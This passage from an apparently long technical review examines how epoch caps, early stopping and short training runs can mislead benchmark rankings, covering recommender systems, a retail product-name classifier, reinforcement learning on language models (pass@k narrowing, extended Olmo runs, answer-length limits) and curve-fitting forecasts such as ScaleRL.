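The strongest methods kept their ranks. LightGCN's gain of 0.0065 was less than a third of its published deficit of 0.0214 to SimGCL. The best graph-based result was 0.1604, from KGCL on the corrected publisher graph, and early stopping had ended those runs within 100 epochs. EASE, a simple linear model that Podstawski added, scored 0.1684. Its weights are calculated directly from a formula in about four minutes, without any epochs, so a training cap can't lower its score. None of the other methods had overtaken EASE by the time early stopping ended their runs.

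Short runs do not always predict the final order well. Huang, Feng and Wu (2026), in *Try Before You Evolve*, had an AI model propose changes to the training code of recommenders, and tested each change in a run of about 15% of the full length. For 38 changes that also had full runs, the correlation between the short-run score and the final gain was only 0.46. The researchers picked the most promising change from each batch. Of the 13 picks that beat the unmodified code in the short run, 11 also beat it in the full run, as did 2 of the 7 picks that had not beaten it in the short run.

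### Small learning rates need more epochs

A cap can also influence which settings researchers choose, because a model with a small learning rate may look poor after 100 epochs but perform better with more training. Chen and colleagues said they had searched over learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, but Podstawski found that their software had never applied these values, so every run used its method's default rate.

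Podstawski therefore tested smaller learning rates on two methods. For LightGCL, the default of 0.001 still gave the best validation score with 500 epochs. At 0.00001, the best epoch was 498 or later, so those runs had still not converged. For KGCL on the corrected publisher graph, the default scored best with every seed under the 100-epoch cap, but with 500 epochs a rate of 0.0001 scored best and raised Recall@10 from 0.1604 to 0.1619. The gain is small, and the result is still below that of EASE. But the KGCL runs at the default rate had stopped on their own well before 100 epochs, so their learning curves would not have shown that the cap had ruled out a better setting.

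### Checking whether the best epoch lies at the limit

Podstawski recommends that benchmarks report the best epoch of every selected setting and flag any that falls at the epoch limit, so that readers can check whether the run had converged. This takes almost no extra work, because the training logs already contain the best epoch. Google gives a similar rule for choosing the length of training. If the best step is consistently in the last 25% of the run, longer training may help, and if it is always in the first 10%, the run is far too long.

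In HuggingBench, reaching the cap was a good sign that a run would improve with more training, since 21 of the 23 runs that reached it did. It was a poor guide to the size of the gain, which ranged from almost nothing to 0.0291 in Recall@10. Checking whether the selected run reached the cap also misses cases like KGCL, where that run had converged but a slower setting would have beaten it with more training. A late best epoch may also be due to a low learning rate. Google warns that if all the learning rates in a search are too small, researchers may wrongly conclude that they need a very long run. LightGCL needed more than 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, but raising the rate was the better remedy.

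The check is also less useful when the learning rate falls to zero at the end of the run, because the final decay usually produces the best checkpoint near the end, whether or not a longer run would do better.

### Eight epochs for product names

A cap on training did overturn a main conclusion in another 2026 study. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer–Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared models that decide whether a product name belongs to a given category, such as milk or beer. Statistical offices need to sort the short, often abbreviated names on shop receipts into such categories to measure inflation. For each of six categories, a program generated 700 correct names and 950 misleading ones, such as "coconut milk" for milk.

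An earlier version of the study trained two small neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM, for 8 epochs, while every other model ran until it converged. Both networks take word order into account, unlike the simplest models, which only record which words occur. The two networks came last in every category, and Beskorovainyi concluded that they were the worst models for the task.

In the current version, both networks train until the training loss has failed to improve by more than 0.0001 for ten epochs. The CNN stopped after a median of 54 epochs and the LSTM after 36. The scores are F1, which combines the share of accepted names that are correct with the share of correct names that the model accepts:

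| Model | 8 epochs | Trained to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| LSTM | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| Three logistic regressions on words | – | 0.965 to 0.967 |
| Logistic regression on character sequences | – | 0.997 |

The two networks still have the lowest averages, but Beskorovainyi now describes them as indistinguishable from the word-based models. That description is based on 30 comparisons, one for each category in each of five random splits of the data. One model counts as ahead only if it wins at least 70% of the comparisons that are not tied. The CNN's deficit is at most half a point (0.005), roughly one wrong answer per test. The evidence for calling the LSTM indistinguishable is weaker, because one word-based model beat it in 20 of 29 untied comparisons, or 69%.

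The result also depends on the stopping rule. When Beskorovainyi set aside a fifth of the training data for validation and kept the best epoch, the CNN scored 0.955 and the LSTM 0.949. Having fewer training examples probably explains the drop. The advice to use simple models still stands, since the networks took more than 200 times as long to train as the fastest model and were no more accurate.

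### Why one conclusion fell and the other mostly stood

The product-name study limited only the two models its conclusion was about, a CNN and an LSTM. Its eight epochs were about 15% of what the CNN needed and 22% of what the LSTM needed. In HuggingBench, every run that improved had peaked by epoch 354, so the 100-epoch cap allowed at least 28% of the necessary training, and the leading methods had mostly finished by the cap.

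The size of the original gap mattered even more. After 8 epochs, the CNN was about 2 points behind the word-based models and 5.1 points behind the character-based model. Further training added 1.6 points, which made little difference against the character-based model, which still won all 30 comparisons. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gained 0.5 points when Beskorovainyi trained it to convergence instead of for the usual three epochs, halving its deficit to the character-based model.

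Within HuggingBench, too, whether a further gain changed the ranking depended on how close the scores were. An extra 0.0065 was too little for LightGCN to catch up with the leading methods. But KGRec's scores on the four released graphs were all within 0.0142 of each other after 100 epochs, and one of them then rose by 0.0262, enough to move it from last place to first.

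## Whether short reinforcement-learning runs hid new reasoning abilities

In HuggingBench, the question was how far one score would rise with more training, but training a language model longer with reinforcement learning can raise one score and lower another. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, and whether the experiments that found no new abilities stopped too soon.

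### Training on answers that a program can check

After pre-training a language model, developers often improve its mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program compares them with the known solution or runs the code on tests. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Training makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely.

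Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer against the other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

GRPO can reinforce only solutions that the model already finds sometimes, because it scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. If the model gives eight answers, each rewarded 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

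Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is the ordinary accuracy of a single answer. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%, because 256 attempts are nearly certain to include a right answer. Now suppose training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises to 45% because the model is much more reliable on average, but pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

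### The case that training narrows what a model can do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In the experiment that tracked the model during training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems, 821 held-out problems from the same collection, and MATH500, an easier set.

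| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Much of the later gain was probably specific to those problems.

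Over the same 300 steps, pass@256 fell on all three sets, but a researcher who had stopped at step 150 would have seen almost no narrowing. In a comparison that uses GRPO's scores from step 150, three other algorithms had held-out pass@256 scores of 69.2 to 69.7, slightly above the base model's. The early score was therefore not a lower bound on pass@256 later in the run.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that other teams had trained. Of 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which was not among the 23 that its starting model solved.

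With enough attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one answer with valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit on what it can solve. They suggested this is because the model learns only from its own attempts. Attempts that depart far from what it learned in pre-training are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

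A claim that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities needs stronger evidence than a claim that it does, because a model that shows none may develop some with more training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would produce a model that overtakes the base model. They tried 32 answers per problem instead of 8, but could run only 220 steps, and the model had not converged. Its pass@128 was higher than with 8 answers. They attribute this to the extra answers, but stopping earlier may also have helped, since pass@k tends to fall as training continues.

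### Longer training and the opposite conclusion

Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), where they reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, using about 16,000 GPU-hours.

That is more than four times as many steps as in Yue's experiment, but the extra length probably doesn't explain the disagreement on its own. Pass@256 was falling in Yue's run, and on the held-out problems it was falling faster towards the end. A longer run would have overtaken the base model only if that trend had reversed. If both results are right, something else must matter as well, such as the starting model or the choice of training problems.

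### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, checked for this by tracking individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems, with eight answers per problem. At several checkpoints, they sampled 256 answers to each of 976 held-out problems.

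The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of these problems. After 2 epochs, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once, but after 20 epochs it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so it may be able to solve a problem recorded as unsolved. Chen and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce a gain, assuming the model's ability has not changed. If the two sets of 256 attempts contain one right answer in total, it is equally likely to be in either set. If they contain five, there is about a 3% chance that all five came from the trained model.

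Judged by which problems were solved at least five times, the losses are much better established than the gains. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems that often, while the trained model solved only 3 of the 38 gained problems that often. Of the 265 problems, 11 were solved at least five times at one or more of the six checkpoints, although looking at six checkpoints also makes a lucky result more likely. Training probably did enable the model to solve a few new problems, but the evidence doesn't support counting all 38.

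Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Once one answer in eight is right, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can improve pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It also shifts probability toward the solutions the model already produces most often, which makes rarer solutions to other problems less likely.

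Researchers tested this by training only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, so they penalised every wrong answer. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems that the model already solved at higher rates tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew as the success rate rose.

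A less extreme version, which gives most weight to the unsolved problems, kept pass@256 about the same as the base model's on two benchmarks (81.1 against 80.9 on one, and 78.5 for both models on the other). On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3, but that is only three more problems out of 30, from a single training run. The result still matters to the dispute because it shows that the fall in pass@256 depends on which problems the model trains on.

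Under the standard method, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 on average over two benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. With a variant that gives less weight to correct answers, stopping at epoch 5 lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points on one of these benchmarks, OlympiadBench, but left pass@256 3.7 points higher than the longer run did. A developer who wants one reliable answer might therefore choose the longer run, but the shorter one would be better for sampling many answers and checking them.

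### A plateau that came from the schedule

A flat pass@1 curve can also be misleading. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 600 steps. Its progress leveled off because the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate until the model could barely change. When they restarted from the plateau with a constant rate, accuracy rose again over the next 2,000 steps.

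Du and colleagues graded every answer in two ways, because the reward required the model to put its answer inside a special marker. The strict grade required the marker, and the lenient grade accepted a right answer in any form. Most of the gain in the first 600 steps came from learning the format. Strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.175, but lenient accuracy rose only from 0.275 to 0.308, which is within the margin of error.

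After the restart, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. The 0.300 appears to be the base model's score rather than the plateau score, because only 10.8% of those answers used the marker, compared with 53.3% at the end of the short run. The distinction matters little because the short run ended at 0.308. The extra 2,000 steps therefore raised accuracy by about 0.10, and nothing in the first run had suggested this gain.

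They also tested whether training had made new problems solvable, by sampling 64 base-model answers to each of 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once. This is weaker evidence against new abilities than it sounds, because the base model was already right on 23.5% of single attempts at these problems. New abilities are more likely to show up on problems that it almost never solves. The check also used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it does not show whether the gain after the restart was within the first model's existing abilities.

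In another test, Du and colleagues put worked examples in the base model's prompt. On GSM8K, this raised its accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the trained model's 0.760 without examples. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised it only from 0.360 to 0.452, while the trained model reached 0.614. Better prompting could therefore produce most of the gain from training on the easy problems, but much less of it on the hard ones.

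### Three more weeks of training for Olmo

The clearest case of a short run that understated a large model's abilities comes from Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in late 2025. Ai2 then continued the model's reinforcement learning and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. According to an Ai2 blog post quoted by VentureBeat, the extension took 21 days on 224 GPUs, with extra epochs over the same training problems. That comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly seven times as many as ProRL used.

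The blog post reports gains of more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the final IFBench score as 68.1, so the first release must have scored about 48 or less. A copy of the model card hosted by FriendliAI shows the mathematics scores at each stage:

| Stage | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
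|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 95.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 95.9 | 76.0 | 70.7 |
| First reinforcement-learning run | 96.1 | 76.8 | 72.5 |
| Extended run | 96.2 | 80.6 | 78.1 |

On AIME 2025, the first reinforcement-learning run added 1.8 points and the extension added 5.6. Judged by the first release alone, reinforcement learning would have looked like the least useful of the three stages. On MATH, the model already scored so close to the maximum that further training could not have raised its score much. These are pass@1 scores, so they do not show whether the model can now solve problems it never solved before. Two scores are also too few to tell whether the extended run had levelled off, or to fit the curves researchers use to predict where a run would end.

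Another group, the AIML-TUDA laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, extended the run of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think to produce *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*. The group trained for 1,850 more steps, about one more epoch, with the same data and a constant learning rate.

| Average score | Change | Original | One more epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | −10.5 | 52.1 | 41.6 |
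| Coding | −1.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics | −0.5 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Reasoning | +0.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Safety | +3.8 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| Instruction following | +6.6 | 64.9 | 71.5 |

Instruction following improved at both sizes, but mathematics improved only in the larger model. The difference may be due to model size or to how much longer the 32-billion-parameter run was. AIML-TUDA regards the drop in coding as noise and the drop in chat as a known side effect of extensive training of this kind. The original chat score was a fair measure of the original model, but it was not a lower bound for the longer run, which scored more than 10 points lower.

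### Training under an answer-length limit

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and letting them finish during training takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore usually set a maximum response length and typically give no reward to responses that are cut off. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found in *Budget Internalization* that models trained this way do better within the limit and worse beyond it.

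One study trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer and tested it on AIME 2024 and 2025. Under the same limit, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the starting model. With 64,000 tokens allowed, it scored 30.2 points lower. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main runs, which covered three models, two token limits per model and three seeds per limit.

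The trained model had learned to write short responses. With 64,000 tokens available, it used about 5,000 on average, while the starting model used about 27,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the trained model's answer and prompted it to keep thinking, up to four times, but its AIME score at 64,000 tokens did not change.

Part of the gain within the 4,000-token limit comes from the model finishing its answers. The starting model never completed an AIME answer within that limit. Forcing it to answer at the limit raised its score by 8.9 points, so most of the 34.8-point gain on AIME must have another source. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forcing an answer added 56.2 points without any training.

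Zavidnyi and colleagues then varied the training method with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The table shows AIME accuracy for one run of each version, by the length allowed in the test:

| Training | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 2.8 | 20.7 | 52.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
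| Strong penalty for moving away from the starting model | 8.9 | 32.4 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| Forced answer when the limit is reached | 0.1 | 7.0 | 31.6 | 66.1 | 77.2 |

Every version that kept more of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens gained less at 8,000. Easier problems do less damage because fewer answers reach the limit, so training does less to discourage long working. Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause the effect. Fine-tuning on solutions that had been cut off at about 4,000 tokens and given a forced ending lowered the score at 64,000 tokens by 38.4 points, while fine-tuning on solutions that were naturally that short raised it by 4.3 points.

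Training a model to give shorter answers sometimes lowers its score only slightly. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored 1.0 point below the starting model at 64,000 tokens, while its average answer shrank from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000. The experiments cover only small models, with four to five billion active parameters, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

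### Which scores a short run bounds from below

A short run's score was usually a safe lower bound on the score after longer training, when both were measured by pass@1 on tasks like the training problems with the same limit on answer length. Longer training raised this score in the experiments of Yue, Chen and Du and in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, but lowered it by half a point on mathematics in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo. The increase could be very large, as it was for Olmo on IFBench. Pass@256, accuracy with longer answers and performance in open-ended chat each fell with longer training in at least one of these experiments, so a short run's score was not a safe lower bound for them.

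Saving checkpoints protects these other scores only if developers also measure them. In Zavidnyi's experiment, the base model (the checkpoint from step 0) was the best one for long answers. A developer who chose checkpoints by accuracy within the training limit would have discarded it. Even if developers measure every score, different checkpoints may have the best values. The Darmstadt laboratory can offer the original model for chat and the extended one for following instructions, but it has no single model with both scores.

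None of these measures from a short run gives an upper bound on what training can add, so they cannot establish that training adds no new abilities. The evidence so far supports Yue and colleagues' view that standard training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable while somewhat narrowing the range of problems the model can solve. It does not support the stronger claim that the base model sets a permanent limit. A better test would track problems that the base model fails in thousands of attempts over a run as long as ProRL's, and count how many the trained model learns to solve repeatedly.

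## ScaleRL and predicting where an unfinished run would end

A lower bound doesn't show how much a longer run would add. Researchers can estimate this by fitting a curve to the scores so far and extending it. This is common for pre-training losses, which follow power laws, but accuracy in reinforcement learning is noisier and cannot exceed 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test a curve for this purpose, and relied on it to design a training recipe called ScaleRL.

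### A curve with a ceiling

Their formula for accuracy after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the accuracy before this training starts. A is the asymptote, the accuracy the run would approach with unlimited training under the same settings. C_mid is the amount of training at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of C. It rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at A.

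One method can therefore beat another by having a higher asymptote or by approaching its asymptote sooner, and the two need not go together. Take two invented methods that both start at R₀ = 0.30 and have B = 2. Method X has A = 0.55 and C_mid = 1,000, while method Y has A = 0.61 and C_mid = 2,500. After 2,000 GPU-hours,

X: 0.30 + 0.25 / (1 + (1,000/2,000)²) = 0.30 + 0.25/1.25 = 0.50

Y: 0.30 + 0.31 / (1 + (2,500/2,000)²) = 0.30 + 0.31/2.56 ≈ 0.42.

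| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 50,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The curves cross at about 4,600 GPU-hours. A laboratory that has only 2,000 GPU-hours should use X. But at that point X can improve by only another 0.05, while Y can improve by 0.19.

### Fitting half of a run

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each held-out problem and recorded the share that were right. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so no unfinished learning-rate decay lowered the mid-run scores.

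Before fitting the curve, the ScaleRL researchers dropped roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems, during which accuracy rises quickly and almost in a straight line. They then tried every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid, and found the best B for each pair. They used the combination with the smallest squared error as the forecast. In the standard test, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours, extended it to 16,000, and continued training to check the forecast. The later scores stayed close to it.

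For the largest test, the ScaleRL team fitted the curve up to 50,000 GPU-hours and trained to 100,000, about six times as many as ProRL used. The forecast was again close. The fitted asymptote was 0.645, and it stayed the same when they dropped the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500. A power law fitted to the same scores was much less stable. Its asymptote was 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually answer everything correctly, but it fell to 0.74 with the later starting point.

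This test was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. On the fitted curve (B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run can have added at most about 0.03 to the score, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have come close. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, provided a slightly harder test. Khatri and colleagues fitted its curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours, when it had made about 90% of its gain, and the forecast remained accurate up to 45,000. The tests are good evidence that a stable run follows the curve once it has begun to level off, but they provide little evidence about forecasts made earlier.

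### Settings that move the asymptote

The asymptote, A, varied by up to ±0.015 across three runs with identical settings, so Khatri and colleagues adopted an error margin of ±0.02. Most of the changes they tried, such as different ways of averaging the loss, mainly affected how fast accuracy rose, but a few raised A by more than the margin.

Numerical precision was one of the settings that changed the fitted asymptote in the ScaleRL experiments. One program writes the answers and another updates the model, and rounding differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training formula divides one probability by the other, so it is sensitive to these differences. Using more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. A fitted asymptote is an estimate for one set of settings, so the original 0.52 was not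 an upper bound on what the method could achieve.

The size of that effect is uncertain. The baseline recipe in those early experiments became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the version with higher precision after about 6,000, so neither recipe could have completed the training its asymptote describes. Khatri and colleagues found that removing the higher precision from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt Scout.

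Larger batches and longer answers also raised the asymptote, but they slowed early progress:

| Setting | A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL (768 answers per batch, about 14,000 tokens per answer) | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batches of 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |

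After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 90% of its total gain and the run with longer answers only 34%. A researcher who compared them at that point would have chosen the shorter limit, which has the lower asymptote. The difference of 0.035 between the asymptotes is slightly larger than the margin of error, and the difference between batches of 512 and 768 is well within it. AIME scores also ended higher with the larger batches and the longer answers, so the improvement is less likely to be an artifact of the fit.

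### When the run ends before the curve bends

Early scores cannot determine the asymptote, for a reason that is visible in the formula. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B.

Early in a run, a higher A and a higher C_mid can offset each other. Suppose a third method, Z, has an A of 0.92, which gives it twice the total gain of method Y, and a C_mid of about 3,540 instead of 2,500. After 1,000 GPU-hours, Y scores 0.343 and Z scores 0.346, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. After 10,000, Y scores 0.59 and Z scores 0.85. Someone who stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours could fit either curve to the same data.

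Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had this problem with language models that play chess. They pre-trained models of different sizes on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs ended before accuracy levelled off, and the data determined the asymptote well enough to use only for the smallest of the four sizes, 20 million parameters. For the other three sizes, they fitted a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score.

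They derived the line from Khatri's curve. At an accuracy of R, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is approximately

B × ln(10) × (R − R₀)(A − R) / (A − R₀).

This slope is close to zero when R is near R₀ or A, and it is largest halfway between them. A nearly flat stretch can therefore mean that a run has barely started to learn or has almost finished.

Shen and colleagues could also predict a run's scores before it started, from the size of the model and the amount of pre-training. When they left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from the others, the typical error was about 0.02. When they left out all the runs of one model size, the error was at most 0.017 for each of the smaller sizes but 0.048 for the largest, which had 680 million parameters.

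*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in measuring how many steps ahead a model can reason. A power law, which has no ceiling, was easy to distinguish from a curve with a ceiling only when a model was near its fitted ceiling. For a model at about 57% of its fitted ceiling, both curves fit almost equally well.

### A straight line or a ceiling?

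Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, argue that the plateau in Khatri's curve lies far beyond the reach of most reinforcement-learning runs. They compared that curve with a log-linear law,

R(C) = R₀ + b ln(C/C_ref),

where b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Such a line has no ceiling and must eventually predict scores above 100%, so it can hold only over a limited range.

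Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice with GRPO, once on mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus some programming. They fitted both laws to the scores from the first 200 steps. On AIME 2024, the model trained only on mathematics scored 33.1% at step 200. The fitted line rises by 3.9 percentage points with each doubling of compute, so it puts the score at about 37% after one doubling, while the fitted curve cannot exceed 36.1%. The two predictions differ by a point or two at double the compute, and by far more after that.

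They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The model trained on both mathematics and programming levelled off, and Khatri's curve predicted its average score better. Both laws had fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, so the quality of the fit didn't help in choosing between them.

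Both laws gave reliable forecasts for mathematics and for the average over the benchmarks, but their forecasts for coding and planning were much less dependable. Cheng and colleagues' test was harder than Khatri and colleagues' in one respect, because it used separate benchmarks, some in subjects the model had not trained on, rather than held-out problems from the training collection.

The fitted asymptotes were less reliable than the forecasts. On LiveCodeBench, the asymptote for the model trained on both subjects was 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they counted steps. The model had scored 0.367 at step 200, so the fits implied that the same run had either about 12 percentage points left to gain or about one, depending on the unit. On MATH500, the asymptote for the model trained only on mathematics was 1.0, the highest value the procedure allowed.

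How far ahead researchers can forecast also depends on what they measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted straight lines to the best results from separate runs at budgets of 10^15 to 10^17 operations, then tested the forecasts at 10 and 100 times the largest of those budgets. Forecasts of the average game score were poor, but forecasts of Elo, a rating based on how often one agent outscores another on the same level, were much better. The Elo errors, expressed as win rates, were about 6% at 10 times the compute and 11% at 100 times.

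At 100 times the compute, the forecast Elo was about 80 points too high in both games. This is consistent with progress beginning to level off, but the longest runs also used predicted settings, which may not have been the best.

A smooth trend can miss temporary reversals like the one seen in the game Craftax. A larger model was ahead of a smaller one at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were switching from fighting enemies, which they had learned first, to entering a dungeon, which earns more reward. Replacing one skill with another needs little extra capacity, so the smaller model could benefit from seeing more of the game for the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every kind of reinforcement learning.

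### Runs that leave the curve

The forecasts assume that training remains stable, but many recipes become unstable, and a curve fitted before that happens will predict gains that the run never makes. In Khatri's comparison of published methods, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's use of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues often traced such failures to answers that hit the length limit. When 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, accuracy typically fell and did not recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, fewer than 5% of answers were cut off for more than 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model.

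*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also fits S-shaped curves, but for unstable runs it uses the best score reached within the budget or before the collapse as the ceiling. Comparing that score with a stable run's fitted asymptote is not quite fair, because the asymptote includes gains the stable run has not yet made.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts on a much wider range of training runs. They collected 682 real runs, showed forecasters the first 20% of each and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on loss curves from pre-training and fine-tuning, but only 0.13 on reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5, which also read each run's settings, description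 and code, scored 0.43 on reinforcement learning.

Failures were even harder to predict. When a failure was 2% of the budget away, the best language models picked the failing run out of a pair about three times in four. In a test of whether monitors could stop failing runs in time, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

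Khatri's forecasts were probably more accurate than Zhao's partly because each one used about half of a run, and because each score came from 16,000 answers. The choice of recipe also matters. Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL from parts that had proved stable, so its predictability is a poor guide to how well the forecasting method would work on an arbitrary run. Zhao and colleagues took their runs from many laboratories and individuals, who had not selected them for predictability.

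### Other benchmarks and other tasks

Even an accurate forecast applies only to the score that researchers fitted. In some of Khatri's small-batch runs, accuracy on the held-out problems kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stalled early. Larger batches avoided the stall. A researcher who watched only the held-out problems would have expected further gains on the benchmarks too.

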